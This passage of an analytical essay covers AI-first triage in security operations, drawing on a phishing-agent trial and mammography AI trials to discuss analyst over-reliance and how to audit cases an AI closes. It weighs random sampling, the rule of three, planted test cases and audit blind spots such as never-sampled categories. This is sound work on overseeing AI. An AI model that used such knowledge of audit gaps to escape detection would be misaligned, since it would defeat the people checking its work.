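The analysts in the trial also lacked their main advantage, knowledge of the organization. They were outsiders with a folder of files, and they couldn't phone purchasing or draw on years of experience with Microsoft's suppliers. In the university SOC that Banstola and colleagues studied, the AI assistant labeled 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of them as benign. Fifteen of the 26 involved the same kind of network tunnel, which looks suspicious in isolation but is ordinary at a university where students run their own devices. The analysts knew this, but the AI couldn't have learned it from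 any of its tools. Analysts with such knowledge should do better than Bono's analysts at rejecting false alarms, and perhaps also at recognizing real threats.

### Threats that the agent calls harmless

When the agent wrongly labeled a threat harmless, 46 percent of the Aware group (26 of 56 analysts) missed it too, compared with 17 percent of the Control group (9 of 52). Each analyst saw only one planted miss, but a difference this large is still unlikely to be due to chance.

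Bono made the planted explanations plausible by ensuring that nothing in them obviously conflicted with the email. The analysts also had good reason to trust them. If 95 percent of harmless verdicts are right, the odds that such an email is malicious are 1 to 19. Unaided analysts flagged 83 percent of the planted misses, but also 35 percent of the emails that the agent correctly called harmless. An analyst's suspicion therefore multiplies the odds by only about 2.4, which brings the chance of a threat to 11 percent. Under the four-to-one scoring, flagging an email is worthwhile only if that chance is above 20 percent. Unless the evidence was unusually strong, analysts would have scored better by agreeing with the agent.

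So some of what looks like over-reliance was a sensible response to the instructions. Effort probably also contributed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work. Disproving a plausible explanation takes extra work, and Bono paid partly for speed. The order of the emails may have mattered too, because the Aware group always reached the planted miss after the flagged emails, while the Control group saw everything in random order. The Blind group's results on the planted misses would help separate the effect of the order from that of the verdict, but Bono's table of errors includes only the Aware and Control groups.

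The Aware group showed no such clear effect on flagged emails. It accepted 54 percent of the planted false alarms, while the Control group wrongly flagged 48 percent of the same kind of email. Bono concludes that analysts weren't automatically accepting the agent's verdicts that emails were malicious. But with one planted false alarm per analyst, the margin of error on that six-point gap is about 19 points either way, so the trial could easily have missed a substantial effect.

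Bono also concludes that showing analysts the emails that the agent calls harmless has little benefit, because they are likely to agree with it anyway. His own numbers don't support that reason. The Aware group caught 54 percent of the planted misses, and analysts would miss these threats if they never saw the emails. The table applies the error rates from the trial to 500 reports, 100 of them malicious, with the agent at 80 percent precision and recall. The last column uses the trial's scoring, in which a perfect result would earn 800 points.

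| Who decides | Threats caught | False alarms | F1 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 80 | 20 | 0.80 | 700 |
| Agent closes "harmless" emails, analysts check the flagged ones | 70 | 11 | 0.78 | 671 |
| Analysts check every verdict | 81 | 64 | 0.66 | 661 |
| Analysts without the agent | 82 | 143 | 0.51 | 586 |

Full review, in which analysts also see the emails the AI judged harmless, raises the number of threats caught from 70 to 81. But to find those 11 threats, analysts have to read 400 more emails and wrongly flag 53 harmless ones. On the trial's scoring, full review is slightly worse than the resolve-benign rule. If missing a threat is more than about five times as bad as a false alarm, full review is better, not counting the analysts' time. Many organizations would set that ratio higher than five, since a single stolen password can lead to a break-in.

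The case for the rule gets stronger as threats become rarer and the agent improves. In the invented queue, analysts would have to read 880 reports to find about five of the ten missed threats, and would raise around 120 false alarms.

The agent alone does better than either arrangement with analysts. It catches almost as many threats as full review, with less than a third of the false alarms. Full review would be better only if missing a threat were more than about 37 times as bad as a false alarm. Bono's data therefore support not having analysts confirm the reports the agent flags just as strongly as they support not having analysts check the ones it judges harmless.

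Hiding the verdict from analysts would help them find more of the agent's misses. The Control group caught 83 percent of the same planted emails, though it also flagged about a third of the harmless ones. That many false alarms would overwhelm a SOC that checked the whole queue this way, but an auditor checking a small sample could manage them.

### How far to trust these numbers

Microsoft makes the agent and employs the study's author, so it had an interest in the result. This is a reason to be cautious about the study's choice of comparisons, but the published tables are detailed enough for readers to calculate results less favorable to the product's design.

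A bigger weakness is that the sample contained only 11 malicious emails. An agent with a true recall of 80 percent would catch all 11 about 9 percent of the time, so a perfect score is weak evidence of how the agent performs on thousands of reports. Microsoft's internal measurements were close to 80 percent, so the scenario with planted errors is a better guide than the one that produced the headline F1 of 0.93.

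Bono made the planted misses from emails that the agent had recognized as malicious. Emails that fool an agent, like Dana's, are probably harder for people too, so analysts might catch well under 54 percent of real misses. That would weaken the case for full review.

Bono evaluated the resolve-benign rule by recombining answers, so the trial also can't show how analysts would behave under it. Analysts who see only flagged emails, shift after shift, may start to confirm them automatically, or may get better at spotting the false alarms. Those in the trial worked a single session, in which they saw five flagged emails and then 20 others.

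The timing data are also inconsistent. Bono's table lists the Aware group's time per email as 2.8 seconds for malicious emails, 1.8 for non-malicious ones and 50.5 for all emails. These can't all be in the same unit. The percentage differences may still be right, but readers can't confirm the 6.5-fold figure from the published times.

Bono also tested a version of the agent from before its general release, and he expects later versions to be more accurate. Microsoft has since announced the general release, and it has extended the agent to some cloud and login alerts, but the trial provides no evidence about how well the agent handles those.

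### Results from live use

Reports from organizations using AI-first triage cover time saved much more than threats missed. Microsoft's *St. Luke’s saves nearly 200 hours monthly with AI-powered Security Copilot agents* (2025) is a customer story about an American hospital network where the agent closes thousands of false alarms. Staff came to trust its classifications and stopped double-checking every incident. The story gives no count of missed threats, and the hospital would have trouble producing one without some form of checking.

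The security staff in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) ranked over-reliance on AI as a greater concern than AI fabrications, and only a minority would trust a language model to make decisions alone. Many were still strongly willing to adopt the technology, citing competitive pressure.

Having a person review every harmless verdict may not add much protection. In Banstola and colleagues' study, the AI assistant labeled 38 alerts benign, and the analysts closed all 38 as benign, so their review changed none of those verdicts. They lowered eight of its 30 malicious verdicts and raised only two of its 108 verdicts overall, both from uncertain to malicious. Nobody independently checked the 38 alerts, so the assistant may have been right every time, but the pattern fits Bono's finding that people mostly go along with a harmless verdict.

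The strongest field evidence comes from Sophos, whose system processed about 3.1 million alerts over six months and closed 61 percent of them. Turcotte and colleagues estimate that it wrongly closed 1.36 percent of the alerts that deserved investigation, or less than one alert per customer per week. Their estimate relies on a sample of alerts that the system would have closed but sent to analysts instead.

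Most of those mistakes did little harm, because one attack usually sets off several alerts. In all but two cases, the system correctly passed on another alert from the same event. Phishing triage may lack this protection, since a single email can be the only sign of a fraud until the money is gone.

The 1.36 percent figure also depends on the analysts' judgment, because Sophos counts a closed alert as a mistake only if an analyst would have investigated it. So the figure leaves out any attack that looks harmless to both the system and the analyst. This has happened at least twice. The system missed two attacks entirely, and Turcotte and colleagues traced both to alerts that analysts had mislabeled and the system had then learned from.

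## What have large cancer-screening trials shown about triage?

Sophos could check its closed alerts only against analysts' judgment. Breast screening has a tougher check, because a cancer that readers miss often grows until a doctor diagnoses it. Researchers can then use a cancer registry to link the diagnosis to the earlier X-ray that looked normal.

In other ways, the work resembles sorting alerts. Norway's national program took about 247,000 mammograms (breast X-rays) in 2024 and found cancer in 0.63 percent of them, according to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026). As in most organized European programs, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either finds something suspicious, a panel of two or three radiologists discusses the images and decides whether to call the woman back for more tests. The Norwegian panels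 discussed 7.2 percent of examinations and called back 3.2 percent of all women screened. Screening staff call this "recall," which is unrelated to recall in the sense of the share of threats caught.

Screening started out stricter than full review because two reviewers checked every case. Researchers have mostly tested whether AI can take over some of the second reviewer's work.

### The MASAI trial

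The best evidence comes from MASAI, a randomized trial in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, The Lancet, January 2026) reports its final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading supported by Transpara, a commercial AI.

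The AI gave each examination in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see every score and, on examinations scored 8 or higher, the AI's marks on suspicious areas. They were supposed to call back any woman in the top 1 percent of risk unless the AI had made an obvious mistake.

The AI never closed a case by itself. A radiologist who could see the AI's assessment read every image, and its score only determined whether a second radiologist read it too. ecancer, an oncology news site, quotes first author Jessie Gommers as saying that the results don't support replacing professionals with AI.

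*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026), a meta-analysis that includes MASAI's interim results, reports a 44 percent cut in readings. This design could cut readings by at most 50 percent, if no examination got a second reader, so a 44 percent cut means that about one examination in nine got a second reader.

The main outcome was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. The researchers had decided in advance that the AI group would pass if its rate was no more than 20 percent higher than the control group's. The observed rate was 12 percent lower, with a confidence interval from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. The AI group therefore passed, but the result doesn't establish that AI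 support reduced interval cancers.

Recall, which medicine calls sensitivity, was 80.5 percent with AI and 73.8 percent without it. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly clears, was 98.5 percent in both groups. The recall figures probably overstate the AI's advantage somewhat. Together with the interval cancer rates, they imply that screening found about 340 cancers in the AI group and 260 in the control group, but the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would therefore have been diagnosed after the two years, or perhaps never. The control group presumably had similar cancers that nobody found, and these don't count as misses. Interval cancers are the safer measure, and they at least favor the AI, with 75 invasive ones in the AI group and 89 in the control group.

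In the phishing trial, nearly half of the analysts accepted a false "harmless" verdict. A radiologist reading alone might similarly look less carefully after seeing a score of 2, and cancers missed this way can also show up as interval cancers. If this happened in MASAI, it didn't happen often enough to push interval cancers past the limit.

MASAI shows that one radiologist with AI, plus a second for the riskiest images, is at least as safe as two radiologists without it. The trial can't separate the effect of the triage from that of the marks, because the women in the AI group got both. It also had no group in which the AI read alone, so it doesn't show what the remaining radiologist adds. The trial took place in one country, with one AI system, one type of mammography device and fairly experienced radiologists.

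### Triage, replacement and the extra reader

Triage is one way to fit an AI into double reading. The AI can also replace one of the two radiologists, with a panel settling any disagreements between the AI and the remaining radiologist. Or it can act as an extra reader, with a panel reviewing any image that the two radiologists cleared but the AI flagged.

Sossavi and colleagues covered the first two arrangements in a pooled analysis of 13 studies and about a million examinations. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports on the third arrangement in GEMINI, a study of 10,889 women around Aberdeen, Scotland. The table compares each arrangement with ordinary double reading and gives 95 percent confidence intervals for the pooled results.

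| Arrangement | First readings by radiologists | Cases for the panel | Cancers found | Women called back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage (Sossavi and colleagues) | 19 to 70% fewer | Unchanged to 29% fewer, where reported | 2% more (2% fewer to 7% more) | 11% fewer (4 to 18% fewer) |
| AI replaces one reader (Sossavi and colleagues) | Usually 50% fewer | 21% fewer to 305% more | 2% fewer (8% fewer to 5% more) | 12% more (10% fewer to 39% more) |
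| AI as extra reader (de Vries and colleagues) | No change | An added 12% of all examinations | 10% more | 11% more |

Triage looks best, but its detection figure partly reflects the thresholds, which the researchers set to find about as many cancers as before. Only two of the 13 studies were prospective. Six counted only the cancers that screening found, so they could not measure how many it missed.

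Replacing a reader has the least predictable effect on workload. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, using the records of 50,000 women from two London centers. They replaced the second reader's original answer with a Google AI's, and 22 readers working in pairs then settled the cases that each center's rules would send to a panel. Human readings before the panel stage halved, but panel cases rose from 891 to 2,158 at the center where panels see only disagreements, and from 2,558 to 3,125 at the center where panels see every flagged case.

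The panel had extra work because the AI flagged many images that the first radiologist had cleared, and each of these went to two more people. A panel case also takes longer than a reading. If it takes five times as long, the published counts imply that the first center saves about a third of its reading time, although Warren and colleagues put the saving at 36 percent.

Replacing a reader can add work after the panel. Hovda and colleagues estimate that replacing one reader would save Norway 3.3 person-years of radiologists' time annually. But if the share of women called back rose from 3.2 to 5.5 percent, the follow-up examinations would take an extra 4.6 person-years, more than the saving. A SOC could similarly overestimate its savings if it counted the alerts its analysts no longer read but ignored the investigations that the AI's false alarms set off.

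The London panels also lost much of the AI's potential benefit. Before they met, the radiologist or the AI had flagged 34 percent of the cancers that doctors would otherwise find only at the next screening round, three years later. After the panels met, only 8 percent were still flagged. Across all cases in the AI arm, the panels dismissed about 3,860 false alarms and about 117 real cancers, or 33 false alarms for each cancer. That ratio is far better than in the phishing trial, where analysts dismissed slightly more real threats than false alarms. The panels' dismissals may still have done more harm than good if the cancers they dismissed were dangerous.

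The panels had some reason to overrule the AI. In 36 of the 84 dismissed cancers whose location was known, the AI had flagged the right woman but marked the wrong place. Panels could also often compare the mammogram with earlier ones, much as an analyst could call the purchasing department about Dana's email. But context can mislead. Earlier images were available for 75 percent of the cancers that panels wrongly dismissed, compared with 51 percent of all panel cases in the AI arm.

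In GEMINI, the AI could only add to what the radiologists found. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's answer, and the AI then flagged 1,345 examinations that they had cleared. Senior readers reviewed these, called back 55 women and found 11 cancers, in addition to the 106 from routine screening. Most of these reviews took less than 30 seconds. The most common reason for dismissing a flag was that an earlier mammogram looked the same.

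De Vries and colleagues also simulated a version in which the AI replaces the second reader only when it agrees with the first that an image is normal. Combined with the extra reader, this would find the same 11 additional cancers, leave call-backs almost unchanged and cut readings by up to 31 percent. That saving is based on one person reviewing each extra flag, but the live panels had two or three. With three, the saving drops to 19 percent. The women's later diagnoses aren't available yet, so we don't know from this study how many cancers both the readers and the AI missed.

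Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, offers the comparison with AI alone that MASAI lacks. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how its radiologists worked without seeing the AI's results, while high AI scores sent examinations to the panel. The rates that Sossavi and colleagues list for its 55,581 examinations work out as follows:

| Who reads | Cancers found | Women called back |
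|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 250 | 1,629 |
| AI only | about 246 | about 860 |
| One radiologist and AI | 261 | 1,556 |
| Two radiologists and AI | about 269 | about 1,720 |

Adding a radiologist to the AI caught about 15 more cancers and led to about 700 more call-backs, or roughly 46 for each extra cancer. The second radiologist added about eight cancers and 170 call-backs. People caught cancers that the AI missed, but they also raised more false alarms. A cancer program might well accept 46 call-backs for each extra cancer. A SOC might accept a similar ratio for a break-in but not for a routine phishing email.

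### When nobody reads the lowest-risk images

Closing cases without a human reviewer is a bigger step, and there is less evidence for it. The main prospective trial is AITIC, in Córdoba, Spain. ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) describes the trial's results for 31,301 women. ScreenPoint makes Transpara, the AI used in the trial, so it has an interest in favorable results.

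The trial evaluated every examination twice, once with standard double reading and once with a strategy in which the AI cleared the low-risk examinations alone and two radiologists read the rest with its support. The AI strategy cut readings by 63.6 percent. It found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 6.3, and called back 5.5 percent of women instead of 4.8 percent.

The extra cancers must have come from the AI's support on the images that radiologists read, since leaving an image unread can't find a cancer. A better measure of the clearances is the 11 cancers that standard reading caught and the AI strategy missed. That is about 6 percent of the roughly 197 that standard reading found, and it's an upper limit on the share missed through clearance, because radiologists may have dismissed some of the 11. In ten of the 11 cases, only one of the two standard readers had noticed the cancer.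 ScreenPoint compares the 11 with 54 cancers that standard reading missed.

Cancers found and call-backs both increased with ordinary mammograms, but ScreenPoint reports no significant change in either with tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography. Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting* nevertheless calls the results consistent across both types of image.

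Radiologists also read every woman's images in the standard way, so no woman in the trial depended on the AI alone. The trial therefore can't show how radiologists behave when they no longer read the easy images. ScreenPoint says that regulators haven't cleared Transpara for this use.

In older data, clearing more cases with AI meant missing more cancers. *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening*, a feasibility study that used 2,652 stored examinations, found that clearing the examinations with the lowest scores would cut reading by 17 percent and miss 1 percent of the cancers. Raising the threshold to cut reading by 47 percent would miss 7 percent, so the additional 30 points would miss six times as many cancers as the first 17. Newer systems seem to do better. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (2026), a commentary, describes a Norwegian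 analysis of 30,724 past examinations in which AI-first triage would cut reading by about 70 percent and miss 2.7 percent of the cancers that screening had found.

A trial that England launched in November 2026 will provide more evidence on AI-assisted screening, but not soon. It will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

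### Applying this to defense

MASAI's 44 percent saving doesn't transfer to a SOC where one analyst reads each report, because there is no second reader to remove. Copying the design would add a second analyst for the riskiest reports, which might catch more threats but would take more time. To save labor, the SOC would have to let the AI close reports that nobody reads, and the Córdoba trial is the relevant one for that approach.

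The finding about panels transfers better because it depends on how often two judges disagree and how long a disagreement takes to settle, and a SOC can measure both before it changes anything. The threshold results are also useful, because a SOC can start by closing only the lowest-scoring cases and then check how many threats it would miss by closing the next group.

A threshold that works on one set of images may not work on later ones. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that researchers had to reset the threshold of Google's mammography AI when they ran it in the background at 12 British sites, because the new images differed too much from the old ones. In GEMINI, the AI flagged 14.6 percent of examinations, up from 13.0 percent in earlier data from the same site. De Vries and colleagues suggest that new software on the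 X-ray machines could be one reason for the increase.

Tumors don't adapt to the screening rule, and missing one woman's cancer doesn't lead to misses in other women. But a criminal trying to fool an email filter can send slightly different versions of a message until one gets through, and then send that version to thousands of people. A threshold that misses 1 percent of threats in last year's data could therefore miss most of next month's campaign.

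Cancer screening also leaves more time to correct a miss. A woman whose cancer the readers miss usually has another screening in two or three years, when some slow-growing tumors will still be treatable, while Dana's firm could lose its money the same afternoon.

The count of misses is the hardest part of MASAI to reproduce in a SOC. MASAI's researchers could wait two years and see which women developed cancer. A SOC that waited two years would count only the attacks that somebody had noticed, and might never count an intruder who copied files quietly. Even when a break-in is discovered, someone still has to trace it back to the alert that the AI closed.

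## How can auditors find the errors in cases the AI has closed?

A SOC has no equivalent of a cancer registry, so it learns about many missed threats only if somebody looks for them. If nobody opens the 880 closed cases in the invented queue, the recorded number of misses stays at zero however many there are, and nobody can calculate recall.

### Why experience may not help

*Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) models what a person can learn about a machine while supervising it. In its example, a doctor decides whether to biopsy each patient, based on the doctor's own assessment and a machine's recommendation. The doctor doesn't know at first whether the machine is the better judge, and orders a biopsy if the chance of disease seems high enough. Only a biopsy reveals whether the machine was right, so the doctor's opinion of the machine changes only when one is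 done.

This can go wrong in the invented queue. Suppose the supervisor knows the AI is one of two types. The better type catches 90 percent of threats and wrongly flags 3.3 percent of harmless reports. The worse type catches 80 percent and wrongly flags 10 percent. The AI is in fact the better type, and the supervisor investigates only the reports it flags.

Each confirmed threat is 90/80 times as likely if the AI is the better type, so it multiplies the odds in the AI's favor by 1.125. Each false alarm is three times as likely if the AI is the worse type, so it divides those odds by three. After a month with 90 confirmed threats and 30 false alarms, the supervisor is almost certain that the AI is the worse type. Nobody checked the strongest evidence in the AI's favor, its 870 correct harmless verdicts, where the worse type would have about 810.

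The supervisor then goes back to investigating whatever looks suspicious, regardless of the AI's verdict. The AI correctly called some of those cases harmless, so the supervisor's trust recovers and the cycle starts again. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that when few enough cases need action, the supervisor of a machine that outperforms them repeats this cycle forever. With the numbers above, this happens when fewer than about 26 percent of reports are threats. When most cases need action, a supervisor who outperforms the machine can become permanently convinced that the machine is better.

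In the model, the supervisor learns nothing from the cases left alone. This is a strong assumption, because someone who knew the true base rate of threats could notice that an AI was flagging too few reports. But a SOC usually doesn't know its base rate, since the missed threats are in the closed cases.

In the model, the supervisor eventually learns whether the machine is better if the machine's advice has no influence on which cases the supervisor checks. Auditors can meet this condition by drawing closed cases at random.

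### What a clean sample proves

Take a larger SOC whose AI closes 900 cases a day. Over several weeks, auditors draw 1,000 closed cases at random, investigate each one and find no threats. The AI may still be missing some. If a share m of closed cases are really threats, the chance of finding none in a sample of n is

(1 − m)ⁿ

This chance falls to 5 percent when m is about 3/n, so if n random checks find nothing, the 95 percent upper bound on the miss rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If 1,000 audits find nothing, the bound is 0.3 percent, or 2.7 missed threats a day.

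Small audits prove little. In the invented queue, the 880 closed cases could still include up to about 50 missed threats after a clean sample of 50. The AI in that example misses ten, and a random sample of 50 would include none of them about 56 percent of the time. If auditors find threats, the 3 in the formula rises to about 4.7 for one threat, 6.3 for two and 7.8 for three.

Lawyers faced this problem before SOCs did, because they use software to help find the documents relevant to a lawsuit among millions. They call the share of unread documents that are relevant "elusion," and they estimate it from a random sample. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes the field's odd fixation on samples of 2,399 documents, which give a margin of error of two percentage points. If none of the documents in such a sample were relevant, the rule of three would put elusion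 below about 0.13 percent.

But an AI with a low miss rate among closed cases can still have poor recall. If the AI in the larger SOC catches ten threats a day and misses at most 2.7, its recall is at least 79 percent. If it catches only one a day, the same audit means its recall could be as low as 27 percent. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021), a critique of the claims made for legal search software, warns that even a sample of 2,400 gives only a coarse estimate of recall, which may expose a major failure but can't guarantee success.

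Security companies often describe their audits as a percentage of cases. Tevet (2025), in *Quality Assurance in Intezer's Autonomous SOC*, says that Intezer's analysts evaluate a random 5 percent of the alerts its AI processes. PwC, a consulting firm that sells a product for checking security tickets, says the usual sample is about 10 percent. But for large queues, the strength of an audit depends on the number of cases in the sample and hardly at all on the percentage. At 5 percent, a company that closes 900 cases a day would audit 45 of them and take more than three weeks to reach 1,000, while a company that closes 20,000 a day would audit 1,000 in a single day.

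Peters and Hencinski (2021) describe a smaller routine at Expel, which runs security operations for other companies. Expel borrowed its method from factory inspection, where published tables give a sample size for each batch. For about 500 alerts a day, the table gave a sample of 20. If analysts had wrongly closed five of the 500, the sample would include at least one of those five only about 18 percent of the time. The daily check can reveal that work has become generally careless, but 1,000 audits would take 50 days.

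Auditors also need to separate serious errors from trivial ones. InfoGuard's *AI Analyses in the SOC*, an account by another security provider, describes a system that sorts errors into classes and tolerates very few in the worst class but more procedural slips. A case with several errors is classed by its most serious one, and the SOC uses the measured quality to decide how closely to check the AI afterwards.

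### Why auditors shouldn't see the verdict first

The rule of three assumes that auditors recognize every threat they look at. If they catch only a share s of the missed threats in their sample, the bound rises to

3 / (n × s)

Bono's phishing trial gives rough values for s. It was 0.54 for analysts who saw the agent's false "harmless" verdict, which puts the bound from 1,000 clean audits at about 0.56 percent. It was 0.83 for analysts who saw no verdict, which lowers the bound to about 0.36 percent. The table converts these bounds into missed threats a day for the SOC that closes 900 cases.

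| Audits with no threat found | Perfect auditors | Verdict hidden (83% caught) | Verdict shown (54% caught) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 27 | 33 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| 3,000 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.7 |

Auditors need about 1,850 clean audits to bring the bound down to 0.3 percent if they see the verdict, and about 1,200 if they don't. Hiding the verdict saves around 650 investigations.

An auditor who receives only closed cases knows that the AI judged every one of them harmless, even if the verdict is removed from the screen. To hide the verdict, the SOC has to mix in cases that the AI flagged, and preferably some known threats. The auditor records a judgment on each case before seeing the AI's answer and explanation.

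Auditing without the verdict produces more false alarms. At the rates in Bono's trial, auditors checking 1,000 closed cases would raise about 350 false alarms without the verdict and 140 with it. A more senior analyst would have to resolve them, and could also make mistakes. If that analyst dismissed one in ten of the real threats the auditors flagged, s would fall from 0.83 to about 0.75.

The 83 percent figure comes from only 52 analysts, so its margin of error runs from about 70 to 91 percent. Real misses are also probably harder to spot than Bono's planted ones, and they are much rarer than threats were in the trial, where a fifth of each analyst's queue was malicious.

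An AI that checks its own closures has a similar problem. Tsegai and colleagues tested two designs in which OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 reviewed its decisions with its earlier reasoning still in view. When the model critiqued its own answers, it corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong. When it wrote and answered its own checking questions, it corrected 25 and changed 132 to wrong.

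Their own design gave better results. One agent challenged each verdict after seeing the evidence but not the reasoning behind the verdict, and a third agent then decided. The third agent corrected 31 wrong proposals without making any right ones wrong. The design also differed in other ways, so hiding the reasoning may not account for all the improvement. Still, buyers of products like PwC's, which uses an AI agent to review every ticket, should ask how much that agent has in common with the AI it checks.

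### Sampling the riskiest cases more often

Most closed cases are harmless, so auditors who sample purely at random spend most of their time confirming that. Auditors can find more errors per hour by sampling some kinds of case more heavily, such as emails about a change of bank details. They then have to correct for the uneven sampling, or they will overestimate the total number of errors.

If πᵢ is the probability that case i enters the audit, each missed threat that auditors find counts as 1/πᵢ missed threats:

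estimated misses = sum of 1/πᵢ over the missed threats found

Suppose 100 of the day's 900 closed cases are high-risk. Auditors check half of those and one in 20 of the other 800, or 90 cases in all. They find three threats in the high-risk group and one in the rest. Dividing each count by the share of cases audited gives an estimate of 3/0.5 + 1/0.05, or 26 missed threats. Without this adjustment for the different audit rates, four threats in 90 audits would suggest 40 among the 900. If the auditors catch only 83 percent of the threats in the cases they check, they should also divide 26 by 0.83, which raises the estimate to about 31.

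The single threat from the low-risk group accounts for 20 of the 26, so the estimate is very unstable. If auditors had happened to miss that threat, the estimate would have been six. The formula also works only if every closed case has some chance of being selected. If auditors never check emails from established suppliers, the estimate leaves out every threat like Dana's email.

The AI's confidence score is not a very good measure of risk, because the AI may be confidently wrong, as it was about Dana's email. The experiments by Tsegai and colleagues suggest two alternatives. One is to look for investigations that turned up nothing. Their agents often treated an empty search as a reason to close an alert, even though it showed only that one search had found no records. Among alerts closed after every search came back empty, about 18 percent were attacks, roughly twice the rate among other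 closures. Both rates would be much lower in a SOC, where attacks make up a far smaller share of alerts than the 18 percent in the tests.

Disagreement between different AI designs is a stronger signal of error. The simplest of the five original designs wrongly closed 91 of the 225 attack alerts. Between them, the other four designs flagged 65 of those 91, and all five together flagged no more than 143 harmless alerts. An auditor who checked only the closed alerts that another design had flagged would have reviewed about 200 of roughly 1,100 and found those 65 attacks. A random sample of the same size would have found about 17.

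The other 26 attacks got past all five designs, so an audit based on disagreement would never select them. An organization therefore needs to choose some of the cases it audits purely at random, however good its risk signals are.

### Planted test cases

When auditors find no errors, there may be none to find, or the auditors may be overlooking threats. A SOC can tell which by planting cases whose answers it already knows. Airports have done this for years with threat image projection, which superimposes a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife on the image of a passenger's bag. Security officers press a button when they see something suspicious, and the system immediately shows whether the item was a test. Airports typically add these images to between 1 and 4 percent of bags. Under EU rules, officers who score too low have to retrain.

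In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues examined how well this works, using about 1.2 million responses from 728 officers at a European airport over four years. They first measured reliability, the share of the variation in officers' scores that reflects real differences between them rather than luck. They split each officer's tests in two and compared the scores on the halves. A reliability of 0.7, good enough for a first indication, took about 100 tests per officer. A reliability of 0.9, the ideal for decisions about an individual's job, took between 357 and 728 tests per officer in six months.

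The researchers then compared the scores with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Officers who scored higher on the planted images were also more likely to find the real items, with the odds rising by nearly half for each standard deviation in score. But officers found only 79 percent of the real items, less than their scores would suggest. The scores are therefore better for comparing officers than for estimating how many real threats get through.

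One reason is that many planted images look fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 officers rate 600 of them. The officers judged 34 percent unrealistic, either because the item was in an impossible position or because no terrorist would hide it there. The share was 65 percent for items lying loose in a tray but only 8 percent for items inside a bag.

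Familiarity may be another reason. Scores at the airport that Buser and colleagues studied rose over the four years, perhaps partly because officers had seen the same images before. As more officers approached a perfect score, it became harder to distinguish between them, and by the end a test needed 189 images to be as reliable as one with 93 had been at the start. The researchers recommend replacing the easiest images when the average score approaches 90 percent.

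In a SOC, planted cases can test either the auditors or the AI. To test the auditors, the SOC mixes known threats into their queue and counts how many they catch. This lets the SOC estimate s for its own auditors instead of borrowing the value from Bono's trial. If a team catches 83 of 100 planted threats, the margin of error is about seven points either way. That is accurate enough to correct the team's overall bound, but 100 tests spread across ten auditors are too few to estimate any one auditor's catch rate accurately. To test the AI, authorized staff can send realistic attacks through the normal reporting process and see which ones it closes. This is closer to the airports' covert tests because it tests the whole process.

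The airport results suggest making planted emails from threats that the AI has missed, and retiring each email before auditors learn to recognize it. Planted emails also need believable headers and links, or auditors will learn to spot the forgeries without getting better at spotting attacks. Even good planted cases cover only attacks that somebody at the SOC already knows about.

### Can weaker judges audit a stronger one?

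If the AI is more accurate than the analysts, it will usually be right when they disagree, so having analysts check it may seem pointless.

This objection holds for an auditor who gets the same evidence as the AI and a few minutes to judge it. But an audit covers few cases, so each one can get much more attention. Reviewing 900 closures for three minutes each takes 45 hours of work a day. In the same time, auditors could spend two hours on each of 22 cases. They could call purchasing about Dana's email, ask the other people who received it, and run tools that would be too slow or expensive for the whole queue.

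Auditors can also wait for more evidence. A week after the email arrived, they can check whether the supplier is complaining about an unpaid invoice, whether anybody logged in to Dana's account from an unusual place, and whether other companies have reported the same link. The AI had none of this information when it closed the case. But by then an attack may already have succeeded, so a SOC could investigate some of its sample on the same day and the rest later.

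Bono's trial illustrates how much the extra effort can matter. Analysts working alone made many mistakes, but people also produced the answers he used to score both the analysts and the agent. Those people were expert graders and security researchers who had analyzed the same emails in depth. They were more specialized than the typical analyst as well as slower, so the trial doesn't show how much of the difference came from time alone.

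More effort doesn't help an auditor if the evidence doesn't exist. For three of the 225 attack alerts in their benchmark, Tsegai and colleagues found harmless activity that had produced an otherwise identical log entry. An auditor couldn't tell from the entry alone whether the activity was an attack. Other records might show which it was, but only if the organization kept them. Logs expire, and criminals take down their phishing pages. Waiting a month may provide no new information if an intruder copied files without causing visible damage.

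The reply also fails when auditors wouldn't understand the attack even with all the evidence. A new technique might use a feature of the company's software in a way that only a few specialists would recognize, and a phishing analyst can't gain that expertise in two extra hours. Auditors could ask an AI to explain the evidence, but they would then be relying on a system that may have the same blind spot as the one they are auditing. As models get better at security work, more of the difficult cases are likely to be of this kind. Auditors would still catch errors that come from missing local facts, such as whether a supplier has really changed banks.

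### Attacks that no past sample covers

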